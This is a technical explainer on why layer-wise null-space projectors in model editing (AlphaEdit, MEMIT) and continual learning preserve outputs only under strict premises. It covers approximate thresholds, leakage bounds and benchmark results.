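# Why layer-by-layer null-space protection fails when several layers change and inputs shift

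## What a null-space projector promises about one layer

Null-space methods change the weights of a trained neural network while trying to preserve chosen parts of its behavior. Developers use them to correct a fact in a language model without retraining it, or to train a model on new material without losing what it could do before. The methods work on one weight matrix at a time. Before adding a change to a matrix, they remove the part that would alter the matrix's output on a stored set of inputs. The matrix's output on those inputs is then provably the same as before.

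### Layers, keys and facts

A linear layer multiplies an input vector k by a weight matrix W to give Wk. Most linear layers in a large language model are in its transformer blocks, a unit that repeats through the model. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token from block to block. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each block adds to it rather than replacing it. Within a block, attention adds information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix (the up-projection), applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix (the down-projection). Normalization rescales the vector before it enters attention and again before it enters the MLP.

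The MLP adds W σ(W_in γ(h)) to the stream, where h is the token's current vector, γ the normalization, W_in the up-projection, σ the nonlinear function and W the down-projection. The key is the input to W, k = σ(W_in γ(h)). It depends on h, and so on every earlier layer.

People who edit facts in a language model usually change the down-projection, because it behaves somewhat like a lookup table, taking in a key that encodes a subject and returning a vector that encodes something about that subject. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) reported evidence for this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to lose the answer. They then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. At the last token of the name, restoring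 an MLP's contribution raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. The MLP effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Their editor, ROME, rewrites a single down-projection, and its edits also worked best at that token and in those layers.

The key for a fact is therefore usually the vector at the last token of the subject's name. The words before the name change this vector slightly, so ROME averages the key over 50 short random texts placed before the name.

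### The projector

Suppose someone has collected keys from the original model and placed them side by side as the columns of a matrix K0. These are the stored inputs. An update Δ leaves a stored key k alone when Δk = 0, that is, when every row of Δ is at right angles to k. The null space consists of the directions at right angles to all the stored keys at once. The projector P keeps the part of each row of Δ that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. It follows that PK0 = 0, and so

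(W + ΔP)K0 = WK0 + Δ(PK0)
= WK0.

Nothing here depends on the size of Δ or on what the update is for.

For example, suppose a layer with two inputs and one output has weights W = (2, 1) and one stored key, (1, 1), for which the output is 3. An editor wants to raise the output for a new key, (1, 0), from 2 to 3. Adding Δ = (1, 0) to W does that, but also raises the output for the stored key to 4. Projecting Δ onto the line through (1, −1), the only direction at right angles to the stored key, gives ΔP = (½, −½). Adding twice ΔP to W gives (3, 0), and the output is then 3 for both keys.

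The protection extends to every multiple of (1, 1) and, when more keys are stored, to every weighted sum of those keys. It does not extend to inputs that are only close to these. On (1, 0.9), for example, the output moves from 2.9 to 3. Each stored key in a new direction also shrinks the null space. In the plane, a second such key would leave no null space, and P would reduce every update to zero.

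### AlphaEdit, step by step

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied the projector to fact editing by adding it to an existing editor, MEMIT. They draw 100,000 facts at random from Wikipedia and use the keys that encode them in the unedited model as the columns of K0. This sample stands in for everything the model knows, which nobody can list in full. MEMIT already relied on the same assumption. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) modeled the keys of existing memories as a random sample of the layer's inputs.

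K0 has 100,000 columns, which makes it awkward to handle, so AlphaEdit works with K0K0ᵀ, a much smaller square matrix whose side is the length of one key. K0 and K0K0ᵀ have the same null space. If a direction u satisfies uᵀK0K0ᵀ = 0, multiplying on the right by u shows that the squared length of uᵀK0 is zero, so u is at right angles to every stored key.

An eigendecomposition splits the space of keys into perpendicular directions. Each direction's eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all the stored keys along it, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no stored key has any component along that direction. Exact zeros are rare in practice, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction whose eigenvalue is at most 10⁻² and treat it as empty (choosing the threshold is a separate problem). The projector is P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the directions kept.

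Next come the new facts. Their keys form a matrix K1. For each fact, gradient descent searches for an output vector that would make the model give the new answer; this step changes no weights. The target vectors form V1, and R = V1 − WK1 is the gap between what the layer should return and what it returns now. If there were earlier rounds of editing, Kp holds the keys of the facts changed then. AlphaEdit chooses the update that minimizes

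‖(W + ΔP)K1 − V1‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKp‖²,

and the solution has a closed form:

ΔP = R K1ᵀ P (Kp Kpᵀ P + K1 K1ᵀ P + I)⁻¹.

R K1ᵀ pairs each correction with the key of its fact, and the P after it removes any part of the update that would change the layer's output for the stored inputs. Inside the bracket, K1K1ᵀP corrects for the size of the new keys and for overlap among them, so that when facts have similar keys, the same change is not applied twice. The identity matrix I comes from the penalty on ‖ΔP‖², keeps the update small and ensures that the inverse exists. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives this term as λI, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

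The term KpKpᵀP penalizes changes that disturb earlier edits. Sequential editing with such a term is called history-aware. For MEMIT-style updates, *BetaEdit* (2026) proves that the accumulated weight change is smaller with a history term than without one. Because the term is only a penalty, an update can still disturb earlier edits if doing so helps the new ones enough, whereas P prevents any effect on directions that the stored keys occupy. MEMIT protects even the stored keys with only a penalty, since its formula has K0K0ᵀ inside the bracket and no P.

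With one new key k, one gap r and no earlier edits, the formula reduces to r kᵀP / (1 + s), where s is the squared length of Pk, the part of the new key that lies in the null space. The layer's output on k moves by a fraction s/(1 + s) of the requested change. In the two-dimensional example s is ½, so the output rises only a third of the way, from 2 to about 2.33. If a key lies almost wholly in protected directions, s is near zero and the edit barely changes the output, because the projection that protects old facts also removes most of the new key.

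All of this concerns one matrix, but AlphaEdit follows MEMIT in spreading each edit over several neighboring layers. It edits layers 4 to 8 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL. The MLPs in these layers all add to the same residual stream, so the edit can be divided among them, and each matrix needs a smaller change. MEMIT first computes the vector that the stream should contain after the last edited layer. It then goes through the layers in ascending order and sets each one's target to the remaining gap divided by the number of layers left, counting the current one. With five layers, the first should supply a fifth of the change, the second a quarter of what remains, and the last everything still missing.

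Changing one layer alters the activations in all later layers, so MEMIT recomputes the new facts' keys before each layer's update. Fang and colleagues, however, compute the projector P only once, before any editing, and use it for every later edit.

They state this guarantee for the whole model, writing in their abstract that they prove "the output of post-edited LLMs remains unchanged" when someone queries the preserved knowledge. But the derivation above shows only that WK0 is the same before and after the edit, which is a claim about a single matrix.

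### Where the idea came from

Null-space projection began as a remedy for forgetting. A network that learns several tasks in turn tends to lose the earlier ones because training on a new task overwrites weights that the old tasks needed. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, proposed orthogonal weight modification, which allows only weight changes at right angles to all earlier inputs. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2019). In one test, a classifier trained this way on inputs from a pretrained feature extractor learned 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters sequentially and reached 93% accuracy, compared with 36% for ordinary gradient descent.

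Two methods from 2021 replaced the step-by-step calculation of the projector with a single decomposition after each task. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) store the main directions of each layer's activations and subtract them from later gradients. They explain that inputs are the right thing to store because the gradient for a linear layer is an error vector times the layer's input, so training can only move the weights along directions that the inputs span. In *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) present Adam-NSCL, whose projection step AlphaEdit adopts. Adam-NSCL projects each training step onto the directions where past inputs have the least energy. They also prove that exact protection in every layer can protect the whole network's output on the old data.

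### How researchers score an edit

Tests of edited models often measure efficacy, which is how often an edit takes effect, and specificity, which is how often answers to unrelated neighboring questions remain correct. If someone edits a model to change Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, the efficacy test checks whether the model now gives baseball as Jordan's sport, and the specificity test checks whether it still gives basketball as Kobe Bryant's.

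The usual test set is CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false edits that Meng, Bau and colleagues built for ROME. Its standard efficacy score counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one, even if the model would actually produce neither. A model so damaged that it ranks the two answers at random will score about 50%, so a score of 50% does not mean that half the edits worked. Before editing, an intact model scores far below 50% because it usually gives the true answer the higher probability.

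ZsRE, a question-answering set, is stricter, since the new answer has to be the model's top prediction. Fang and colleagues report both scores for Llama 3 after 2,000 edits in batches of 100:

| Editor | CounterFact efficacy (%) | CounterFact specificity (%) | ZsRE efficacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.85 | 89.48 | 36.99 |
| ROME | 64.40 | 49.44 | 2.01 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 | 51.56 | 34.62 |
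| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 67.88 | 94.47 |

Judged on CounterFact alone, ROME seems to succeed on almost two thirds of its edits, but on ZsRE it scores 2%, well below the unedited model. The problem is even plainer with MEND, an editor that uses small auxiliary networks to compute weight changes. On GPT-2 XL it scores 50.80% for efficacy and 49.20% for specificity, which add up to exactly 100%, as expected from a model that chooses between the two answers without regard to the subject. Its efficacy on ZsRE is zero.

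Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's Llama 3 results with the released code, getting 99.25% efficacy and 68.96% specificity on CounterFact. Specificity was 89.48% before editing, so even the projected edits reduced performance by more than 20 points on questions they were not meant to affect.

That loss is consistent with the algebra. The neighboring questions may produce keys that are not among the stored ones. The edits also changed five layers, and changes to earlier layers may have shifted the inputs to the last four. Suresh and Hariharan call the guarantee "local to that snapshot", meaning the fixed sample of keys used to build P. The projector preserves only one matrix's output on those keys, but people who use an edited model need the whole network to behave correctly on whatever they type.

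## When the layer promises add up to a promise about the whole network

Changing several layers does not in itself break a projector's protection, even though each change could alter what the next layer receives. Wang and colleagues proved that if each layer's update has exactly zero effect on that layer's stored inputs, the whole network's output on the old data stays the same, however many layers change.

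### The proof

Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues concerns a network of linear layers, each followed by a fixed nonlinear function σ. Each layer has its own W, Δ, P and K0, with a superscript for the layer number. Wang and colleagues write keys as rows and state the condition as XΔw = 0. With keys as columns, it becomes ΔPK0 = 0.

The proof, which Wang and colleagues give in their supplement, follows the old data forward through the network. The first layer's input is the data itself, which no change of weights can affect. After the update this layer still receives K0⁽¹⁾, and so

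(W⁽¹⁾ + Δ⁽¹⁾P⁽¹⁾)K0⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾K0⁽¹⁾.

The second layer therefore receives the same input as before, σ(W⁽¹⁾K0⁽¹⁾). This matrix is K0⁽²⁾, so the second layer's update doesn't change its output either. The same argument applies to each later layer.

Training consists of many small updates, so the proof needs a second induction, over steps. After the first step, every layer still receives the same inputs from the old data as it did at the start, so the same argument applies to the second step. The size of the learning rate doesn't matter, because it scales an update whose effect on those inputs is zero. The layers can change together or one after another, because the argument goes through them in the order the data does, not the order in which they are edited.

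For example, suppose a network has two inputs. Its first layer has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second layer is (1, 1). On the stored input (1, 1), the first layer gives (3, 1) and the network gives 4. An update then adds (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1), to the first row of the first layer. It also adds (1, −3), which is at right angles to (3, 1), to the second layer. Both layers' outputs on (1, 1) are unchanged, but on (1, 0), which was not stored, the network's output rises from 2 to 6.

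The argument also holds for transformers, which contain attention and normalization as well as linear layers. As long as nobody changes their parameters, attention and normalization are fixed functions, so they return the same result when they receive the same vectors at every token. In a model edited at layers 4 to 8, the keys at layer 4 stay the same because nothing before them has changed. If the update to layer 4 has no effect at any token of a prompt, layer 5 receives its original keys, and the same reasoning applies at each later layer to the end of the model.

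### The four premises

The step from (W + ΔP)K0 to WK0 holds only if ΔPK0 is exactly zero at every layer. Suppose the first update in the example were (1, −0.9) instead of (1, −1). The first layer would then give (3.1, 1), the second update would no longer cancel, and the network would return 4.2 instead of 4. Wang and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic to count on an exact null space. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, give a shorter version of the same induction and add that it no longer holds for the low-rank approximation used in practice. The damage depends on the size of the approximation error, but *PLATE* (2026) proves that if the permitted updates can shift old outputs even slightly, at least one of them raises the loss on the old task.

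Every trainable parameter on the path from input to output must obey such a constraint. The proof uses σ to go from one layer to the next, so it assumes that training leaves σ unchanged. A trainable bias breaks this assumption because it adds the same vector to the layer's output on every input, regardless of W. Appending a constant 1 to each key turns the bias into another column of W, which the projector can then cover. The gains in normalization layers must also be constrained, as must attention's own matrices, which need projectors built from their inputs at every token. The requirement extends to adapters. LoRA, for instance, adds a product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen W, so the condition is BAK0 = 0, which holds for any B if A is fixed so that AK0 = 0.

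The original experiments differ in how well they meet this premise. Saha and colleagues use no biases, and they train the parameters of batch normalization (which rescales activations using statistics of the data) on the first task only. Wang and colleagues keep training those parameters and only penalize changes to them, so the lemma doesn't cover their networks. They do give each task its own final classifier, which they freeze after training on that task.

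Some parameters need a different condition. In *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train prompts, which are extra vectors placed alongside the image tokens at the input of each frozen transformer layer. Prompts affect the other tokens through normalization and attention rather than a single matrix product, so the linear condition does not apply. Lu and colleagues instead derive two conditions. One preserves the attention scores between image tokens and prompts, and the other preserves the information that attention collects from the prompts. The derivation also requires each update to preserve the prompts' mean and spread, which normalization depends on, but training enforces this only through a penalty.

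The input must be one of those stored, along with its full context, because the induction begins with the data that produced K0⁽¹⁾ and does not apply to other data. If K0 holds only the key at the last token of each subject's name, an update may change the layer's output at the other tokens, and attention in a later layer can then carry that change to the subject. A single layer also protects weighted sums of its stored keys, but this protection does not extend to the network, because the result of applying σ to such a sum need not be a weighted sum of the keys stored at the next layer.

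Even the old training data may lie outside the stored set. On one image benchmark, Saha and colleagues build K0 from 125 of each task's 4,750 training images. Wang and colleagues use all the training images, and their training losses on the first three tasks stay roughly level while the network learns ten tasks. On test images, which they did not store, accuracy on earlier tasks falls by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The approximate null space may account for part of that drop.

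Finally, the stored inputs must match the ones each layer receives in the current network. The second layer's update cancels only because that layer receives K0⁽²⁾. If someone fine-tuned an earlier layer without projection after K0 was collected, the same data now produces different keys, and P protects the wrong directions.

### Why old recordings can remain valid

Lemma 1 requires keys from the network just before the new training. With a series of tasks, developers would have to run all the old data through the network again before each new task, and often they no longer have that data. Wang and colleagues avoid this in Lemma 2 by recording each task's keys once, right after the network learns that task, and placing them all side by side. If later updates have no effect on any of the recorded keys, the outputs on every earlier task stay the same.

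Suppose a network learns tasks A, B and C in turn, and a developer records A's keys after training on A. Training on B with exact projection does not change those keys, so recording them again just before training on C would give the same matrix. The old recording is still accurate because every update since then has met the premises.

If training on B moves A's keys even slightly, the recorded keys are out of date. During training on C, the projector protects the keys that A's data used to produce, not the ones it produces now. The calculation doesn't show this error, because ΔPK0 is still zero for the recorded K0. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning*, point out that an approximate null space disturbs old tasks, and that the disturbance makes later estimates of the null space worse. AlphaEdit is exposed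 to the same problem because it never recomputes P.

A developer can avoid the problem by freezing everything before the layer that changes. Yu, Cheng and Zhang (2026) do this in *Projector Subspace Optimization for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, using a model that answers questions about images. They train only the last linear layer of the component that turns image features into input for the language model, so a given image always produces the same keys at that layer. But they deliberately don't preserve old outputs exactly. They choose update directions that help the new task a lot relative to how much they disturb those outputs.

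When the features are frozen, a simple formula gives the amount by which such a disturbance raises the old task's loss. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, considers a single linear output trained with squared error that fits the old task as well as possible. An update Δ then raises the old task's loss by exactly ½ΔΣΔᵀ, where Σ is the average of kkᵀ over the old task's keys. The increase is zero only when Δ lies in the null space. The formula becomes unreliable when earlier layers also change, and in some deep networks the correlation between its predictions and the actual forgetting fell to about 0.4.

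Even when all four premises hold, the guarantee covers only the network's outputs, and later learning may still differ. *Intrinsic-Extrinsic Coupling in Learning Dynamics* (2026) makes this point with a short calculation. If g is the gradient of the loss at a layer's output, the gradient passed back to the earlier layers is Wᵀg before the update and Wᵀg + PΔᵀg after it. The extra term is generally not zero, even on stored inputs, so the edited model may change differently from the original if someone later trains the earlier layers without projection.

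### Exact and first-order protection

Some methods project away from stored gradients instead of stored inputs, and their protection is weaker. In orthogonal gradient descent, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, take a sample of old examples and store the gradient of the network's output on each one with respect to all the weights. Every step on a new task must then be at right angles to these gradients. With all the weights in one vector θ, a step s changes the output on an old example x to

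f(x; θ + s) = f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·s + terms of order ‖s‖².

The projection removes the first-order change in the output but leaves the higher-order changes. Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1. On the input 1 it returns 1, and the gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 1). A step of (s, −s) is at right angles to this gradient, yet it changes the output to (1 + s)(1 − s) = 1 − s². The output falls by 1% when s = 0.1 and by 25% when s = 0.5.

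Projection against stored inputs leaves no such remainder, because ΔPk is zero for an update of any size. By the induction, the whole network's output on those inputs is then exactly unchanged. In the two-weight example, however, input projection would allow no update, because each layer's input space is one-dimensional and a single stored key spans it.

Exact protection therefore leaves less freedom to update the layer. For a layer with d outputs and m independent stored keys, ΔPK0 = 0 imposes m × d conditions, whereas making the update orthogonal to one gradient per example imposes only m. An update that meets the key conditions also meets the gradient conditions, but the reverse isn't always true. If the layer sees one key per example, the gradient with respect to W has the form gkᵀ, and its inner product with the update is gᵀΔPk, which is zero whenever ΔPk = 0 but can also be zero when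 ΔPk is not.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning*, call the condition on inputs overly restrictive and instead project updates against the gradient of the loss on each old example. This protects the old task only near the current weights, so they have to check the size of each step. They shrink the step until the old examples' gradients span nearly the same directions before and after it (an average cosine of at least 0.95), and reject it if the old loss rises.

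The choice of gradient matters too. Farajtabar and colleagues avoid the gradient of the loss because it is close to zero on examples the network already fits well, so it carries little information about them. Averaging gradients over examples is also risky, because a step at right angles to the average can still raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others. In *Past, Future, All at Once* (2026), replacing separate gradients with their average reduced retention to the level of PiSSA, a fine-tuning method without this protection.

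Orthogonal gradient descent is also weakened by storing gradients computed at the old weights. Störk shows that this kind of protection is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps, with the protected directions recomputed at every step. Farajtabar and colleagues report that their method works less well with large learning rates. They tested it on five handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 93.2% for training on all five together.

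Saha and colleagues ran ten such tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 14 percentage points with orthogonal gradient descent and 3 points with their own input-based method, which used a learning rate ten times as high. The two methods also store different amounts of information about old tasks, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference.

### What breaks each premise in practice

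Common steps in editing and fine-tuning break every one of the premises behind the whole-network guarantee:

| Premise | Where the proof needs it | Practical step that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The null space is exact at every layer | ΔPK0 = 0 | Treating directions with small eigenvalues as if they were empty |
| Every trainable parameter on the path is constrained | The functions between layers stay the same | Training biases, normalization gains, attention matrices or adapters without suitable constraints |
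| The input and its full context are stored | The first layer receives K0⁽¹⁾, and the same holds at every token | Using new prompts, putting a known fact in a new context, or storing the key at only one token |
| The stored inputs describe the current network | Each later layer still receives its own K0 | Reusing an old projector after unprojected training or many approximate updates |

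## Building the projector: why the null space is only approximate

The keys collected from a real language model normally have some component in every direction. The exact null space then contains only the zero vector, so an exact projector would reduce every update to zero. Developers therefore choose a threshold τ and treat every direction with an eigenvalue below τ as part of the null space. As a result, a projected update can change the layer's output even on the stored inputs, by an amount that depends on τ and the size of the update.

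### Why no direction is empty

A key in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 14,336 components, and AlphaEdit stores 100,000 keys. A direction is empty only if some weighted combination of the components equals zero for every key. This would happen if a component were never active, but it is otherwise unlikely. *BetaEdit* likewise describes K0K0ᵀ as typically full rank, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive.

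Many of the eigenvalues are very small, though, because keys vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose the stored keys are (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). The eigenvalues of K0K0ᵀ are then about 3.807 and 0.0026. With τ = 0.01, the projector keeps the direction of the smaller one, (0.689, −0.725). The two keys have components of −0.035 and 0.037 along this direction, so an update of length 1 along it changes the layer's outputs for those keys by the same amounts. Longer updates change the outputs proportionally more. If the null space were exact, an update of any size would leave both outputs unchanged.

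### The leakage formula

Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of K0K0ᵀ and λᵢ their eigenvalues. The leakage is ΔPK0, a matrix with one column for each stored key, and its squared size is the sum of its squared entries:

‖ΔPK0‖² = tr(ΔP K0K0ᵀ PΔᵀ).

Writing K0K0ᵀ as Σ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ splits this into one term per direction. P leaves each retained direction unchanged and turns each removed one into zero, so only the retained directions contribute:

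‖ΔPK0‖² = Σ λᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖², summed over the directions with λᵢ ≤ τ.

Each term multiplies the energy of the stored keys in a direction by the squared strength of the update in that direction. Since no retained λᵢ exceeds τ, the sum is at most τ‖ΔP‖². The leakage is the square root of this sum, so it is at most √τ‖ΔP‖, which is about 0.14‖ΔP‖ for τ = 0.02 and 0.1‖ΔP‖ for τ = 0.01.

The leakage reaches this limit only if the whole update lies in directions with eigenvalues at the threshold. An update confined to directions with much smaller eigenvalues leaks far less. The limit also holds for the combined effect of many updates made with the same P, because their sum is also a projected update. The limit then depends on the norm of the accumulated change.

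### Whether τ applies to a sum or an average

The formula takes K0K0ᵀ as a sum over the stored keys. Software often divides the matrix by the number of keys, n, which leaves the eigenvectors as they were but makes every eigenvalue n times smaller. The same τ then permits much more leakage. With 100,000 keys and τ = 0.02, the limits are:

| Matrix to which τ applies | Total leakage at most | Root-mean-square change per key at most |
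|---|---|---|
| Sum over keys | 0.14 ‖ΔP‖ | 0.00045 ‖ΔP‖ |
| Average over keys | 45 ‖ΔP‖ | 0.14 ‖ΔP‖ |

The two readings differ by a factor of √n, or about 316. Fang and colleagues write K0K0ᵀ as a sum, but one of their settings suggests that the experiments used an average. They reuse MEMIT's configuration, which for Llama 3 includes a weight of 15,000. *BetaEdit* gives MEMIT's formula with this weight multiplying K0K0ᵀ. With a sum, the stored keys would count as much as 1.5 billion new ones and an edit could hardly take effect, whereas with an average they count as much as 15,000. If AlphaEdit applies its threshold to the same averaged matrix, the second row of the table gives the relevant limits.

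Published accounts of AlphaEdit also disagree about its settings. Fang and colleagues give the threshold as 0.01, while *BetaEdit* cites them for 0.02. Their formula sets the strength λ of the size penalty ‖ΔP‖² to 1, but *BetaEdit* uses 10 and attributes that to them too. Anyone reproducing the method should therefore take both values, and the scaling of the matrix, from the code that built the projector.

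### Why a small share of energy can still matter

Adam-NSCL, the method from which AlphaEdit takes its projection step, avoids the scaling problem by using a relative threshold. It keeps every direction whose eigenvalue is at most *a* times the smallest one, where the developer chooses *a*. Dividing the matrix by *n* divides every eigenvalue by *n*, so the method keeps the same directions.

To check that the retained directions were nearly empty, Wang and colleagues computed those directions' share of the input energy, which is the sum of the retained eigenvalues divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. They tested 20 layers of ResNet-18, an image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, with a = 50. They judged the approximation reasonable because the share was below 5% in every layer, with a maximum of 2.3%.

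Energy is squared length, however, so a small share of energy can correspond to a sizable part of the input. In the layer with the highest share, 0.023, the supposedly empty part of a typical input was about 15% as long as the whole input (root mean square), because √0.023 ≈ 0.15. A large update confined to that part can still change the output considerably.

Wang and colleagues also varied a while training on three series of image-recognition tasks. Their measure of forgetting was backward transfer, the average change in test accuracy on earlier tasks after the network has learned the later ones. The table gives it in percentage points:

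| Benchmark | a = 10 | a = 20 | a = 30 | a = 40 | a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | −1.60 | −1.96 | −2.54 | −2.86 | −2.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | −2.74 | −3.38 | −3.66 | −4.77 | −5.37 |
| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | −6.05 | −7.19 | −8.96 | −10.14 | −11.57 |

Forgetting grew with every increase in a on all three benchmarks. Only the threshold changed within each row, so at least part of the forgetting is due to the approximation. The forgetting that remained at a = 10 may also reflect the unstored test images and the loosely constrained normalization parameters.

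A looser threshold also leaves more room to learn new tasks, and the threshold that protected old tasks best did not give the best overall accuracy. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, average accuracy rose from 73.77% at a = 10 to 75.03% at a = 50, even though the network forgot more. On TinyImageNet, it peaked at 59.1% at a = 20 and fell to 57.14% by a = 50.

A relative threshold has its own weakness because it is a multiple of the smallest eigenvalue, which is often the least reliable number in the calculation. In one layer of the CIFAR-100 network, the eigenvalues ranged from about 100 down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Single-precision arithmetic keeps roughly seven significant digits, so when such a matrix is computed in single precision, its smallest eigenvalues are mostly rounding error and the threshold is largely arbitrary.

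### Measured leakage in AlphaEdit

*BetaEdit*, published in 2026, tests directly whether AlphaEdit preserves the outputs it is meant to preserve. The measure is

‖(W + Δ)K0 − V0‖,

where V0 = WK0 holds the original outputs and Δ is the total change after all the edits so far. With exact projection it would stay at zero. Over 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3, it rose steadily instead, both with and without the term that protects earlier edits. It was often higher than for MEMIT, which has no projector.

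The two objectives suggest why an editor with a projector can leak more than one without. MEMIT adds a penalty on the leakage ‖ΔK0‖², which weights each direction by its eigenvalue λᵢ. AlphaEdit drops this penalty because it would be zero if PK0 were zero. Its remaining penalty, on ‖ΔP‖², weights all retained directions equally. An update along a direction with an eigenvalue just below the threshold is therefore penalized no more than an equal update along one with an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller, although it causes a thousand times as much squared leakage.

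The measurement is limited evidence about the threshold because it gives the total leakage, which depends on the size of the accumulated update as well as on the directions the projector keeps. Dividing by the norm of that update would separate the two causes. The measurement also uses keys recorded from the original model, so it misses how edits to earlier layers change the keys.

The remedy in *BetaEdit* is to put MEMIT's penalty back inside the projected problem. If μ is its weight, the update for a single round of editing becomes

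ΔP = R K1ᵀ P (λI + (K1K1ᵀ + μK0K0ᵀ)P)⁻¹.

The penalty coefficient for a retained direction is now λ + μλᵢ instead of λ. With λ = 10 and μ = 3,000, the coefficient is 70 for a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.02 and 10.3 for one with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. This shifts the update toward directions in which the stored keys have only small components. The projector still blocks the strongest directions completely, and the penalty limits leakage through the rest.

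The weight μ needs tuning. In tests with 5,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, efficacy and specificity both fell almost to zero when μ was 0 or 10. Larger values restored them, but at 10,000 the penalty restricted the new edits and efficacy fell. The penalty also matters more for some models than others. Removing the tuned penalty reduced efficacy from 89.0% to zero on Llama 3, but only from 96.6% to 95.9% on GPT-J.

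On short runs the benefit is harder to see. After 300 single CounterFact edits to Llama 3, scored by the model's top prediction as on ZsRE, the three editors compared as follows:

| Editor, each with a history term | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 21.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 19.4 |
| *BetaEdit* | 96.8 | 19.0 |

Specificity before editing was 22.3%, so MEMIT came closest to leaving the neighboring questions unchanged. On ZsRE, however, restoring the penalty raised efficacy from AlphaEdit's 86.0% to 98.0%, close to MEMIT's 98.5%. Neither editor with a projector beat MEMIT's efficacy in these two tests. Both did better on paraphrased CounterFact prompts, where AlphaEdit succeeded on 71.5%, *BetaEdit* on 70.4% and MEMIT on 61.0%. They also did slightly better on ZsRE specificity, at 40.1% and 40.3% compared with MEMIT's 39.5%. For longer runs, *BetaEdit* also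 updates the projector regularly, which keeps a model usable for 10,000 edits.

### How much the projector contributes

If projected edits leak, AlphaEdit's high scores may come from something other than the projection. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FisherEdit* that they come mainly from the penalty on update size. They applied about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, changing the projector and the penalty separately.

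Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the default threshold, so the projector P removed those and kept more than 14,000 others. This made P almost the identity matrix, which would leave every update unchanged. The projectors for the other edited layers were similar, as were those for two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B.

This alone does not show that P has no effect, because a few directions can hold most of the stored keys' energy. In the two-key example above, P removes one of two directions, but that direction holds 99.9% of the energy. Switching P off is a better test. When Yang and colleagues did this at the same values of λ, the curves for efficacy, success on paraphrased prompts and specificity almost overlapped with the originals over most of the range.

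Their detailed figures nevertheless suggest that the projector has a small effect on specificity. To test their own editor, which penalizes changes to sensitive weights more heavily, they also ran a version that penalizes all weights equally and uses no projector. According to the formulas, this is AlphaEdit with P switched off. Both versions below use λ = 10⁻³ on Llama 3:

| Version | Efficacy (%) | Success on paraphrases (%) | Specificity (%) |
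|---|---|---|---|
| With projector | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |
| Without projector | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |

The difference in specificity is 2.7 points. Three runs of standard AlphaEdit with the edits in different orders had a standard deviation in specificity of only 0.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The projector appears to protect some neighboring answers with almost no harm to the edits, but its contribution is modest.

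The size penalty had a much larger effect. With the projector fixed, raising λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10 took all three scores from collapse to normal. During editing, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude at λ = 10⁻⁵, showed large temporary spikes at 10⁻⁴, and stayed bounded at 10⁻³ and above. The penalty matters even with a projector in place because the limit in the leakage formula grows in proportion to ‖ΔP‖.

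Once the updates are stable, the exact value of λ matters much less. Yang and colleagues tried four values from 10⁻³ to 1 and state that the average of the three scores varied by at most 0.81 points. That is correct for Llama 3, but their results for Qwen2.5 vary by 1.56 points, from 75.76 to 77.32. Regularization thus seems to need a minimum strength more than it needs fine tuning.

They also tested whether the default projector was too weak. Lowering τ, which removes more directions, raised specificity as expected but sharply reduced efficacy and success on paraphrases. The removed directions also contain parts of the new keys that the layer needs to distinguish the edited subject from others. This matches the single-key formula, in which an edit achieves less of the requested change when P leaves less of the new key.

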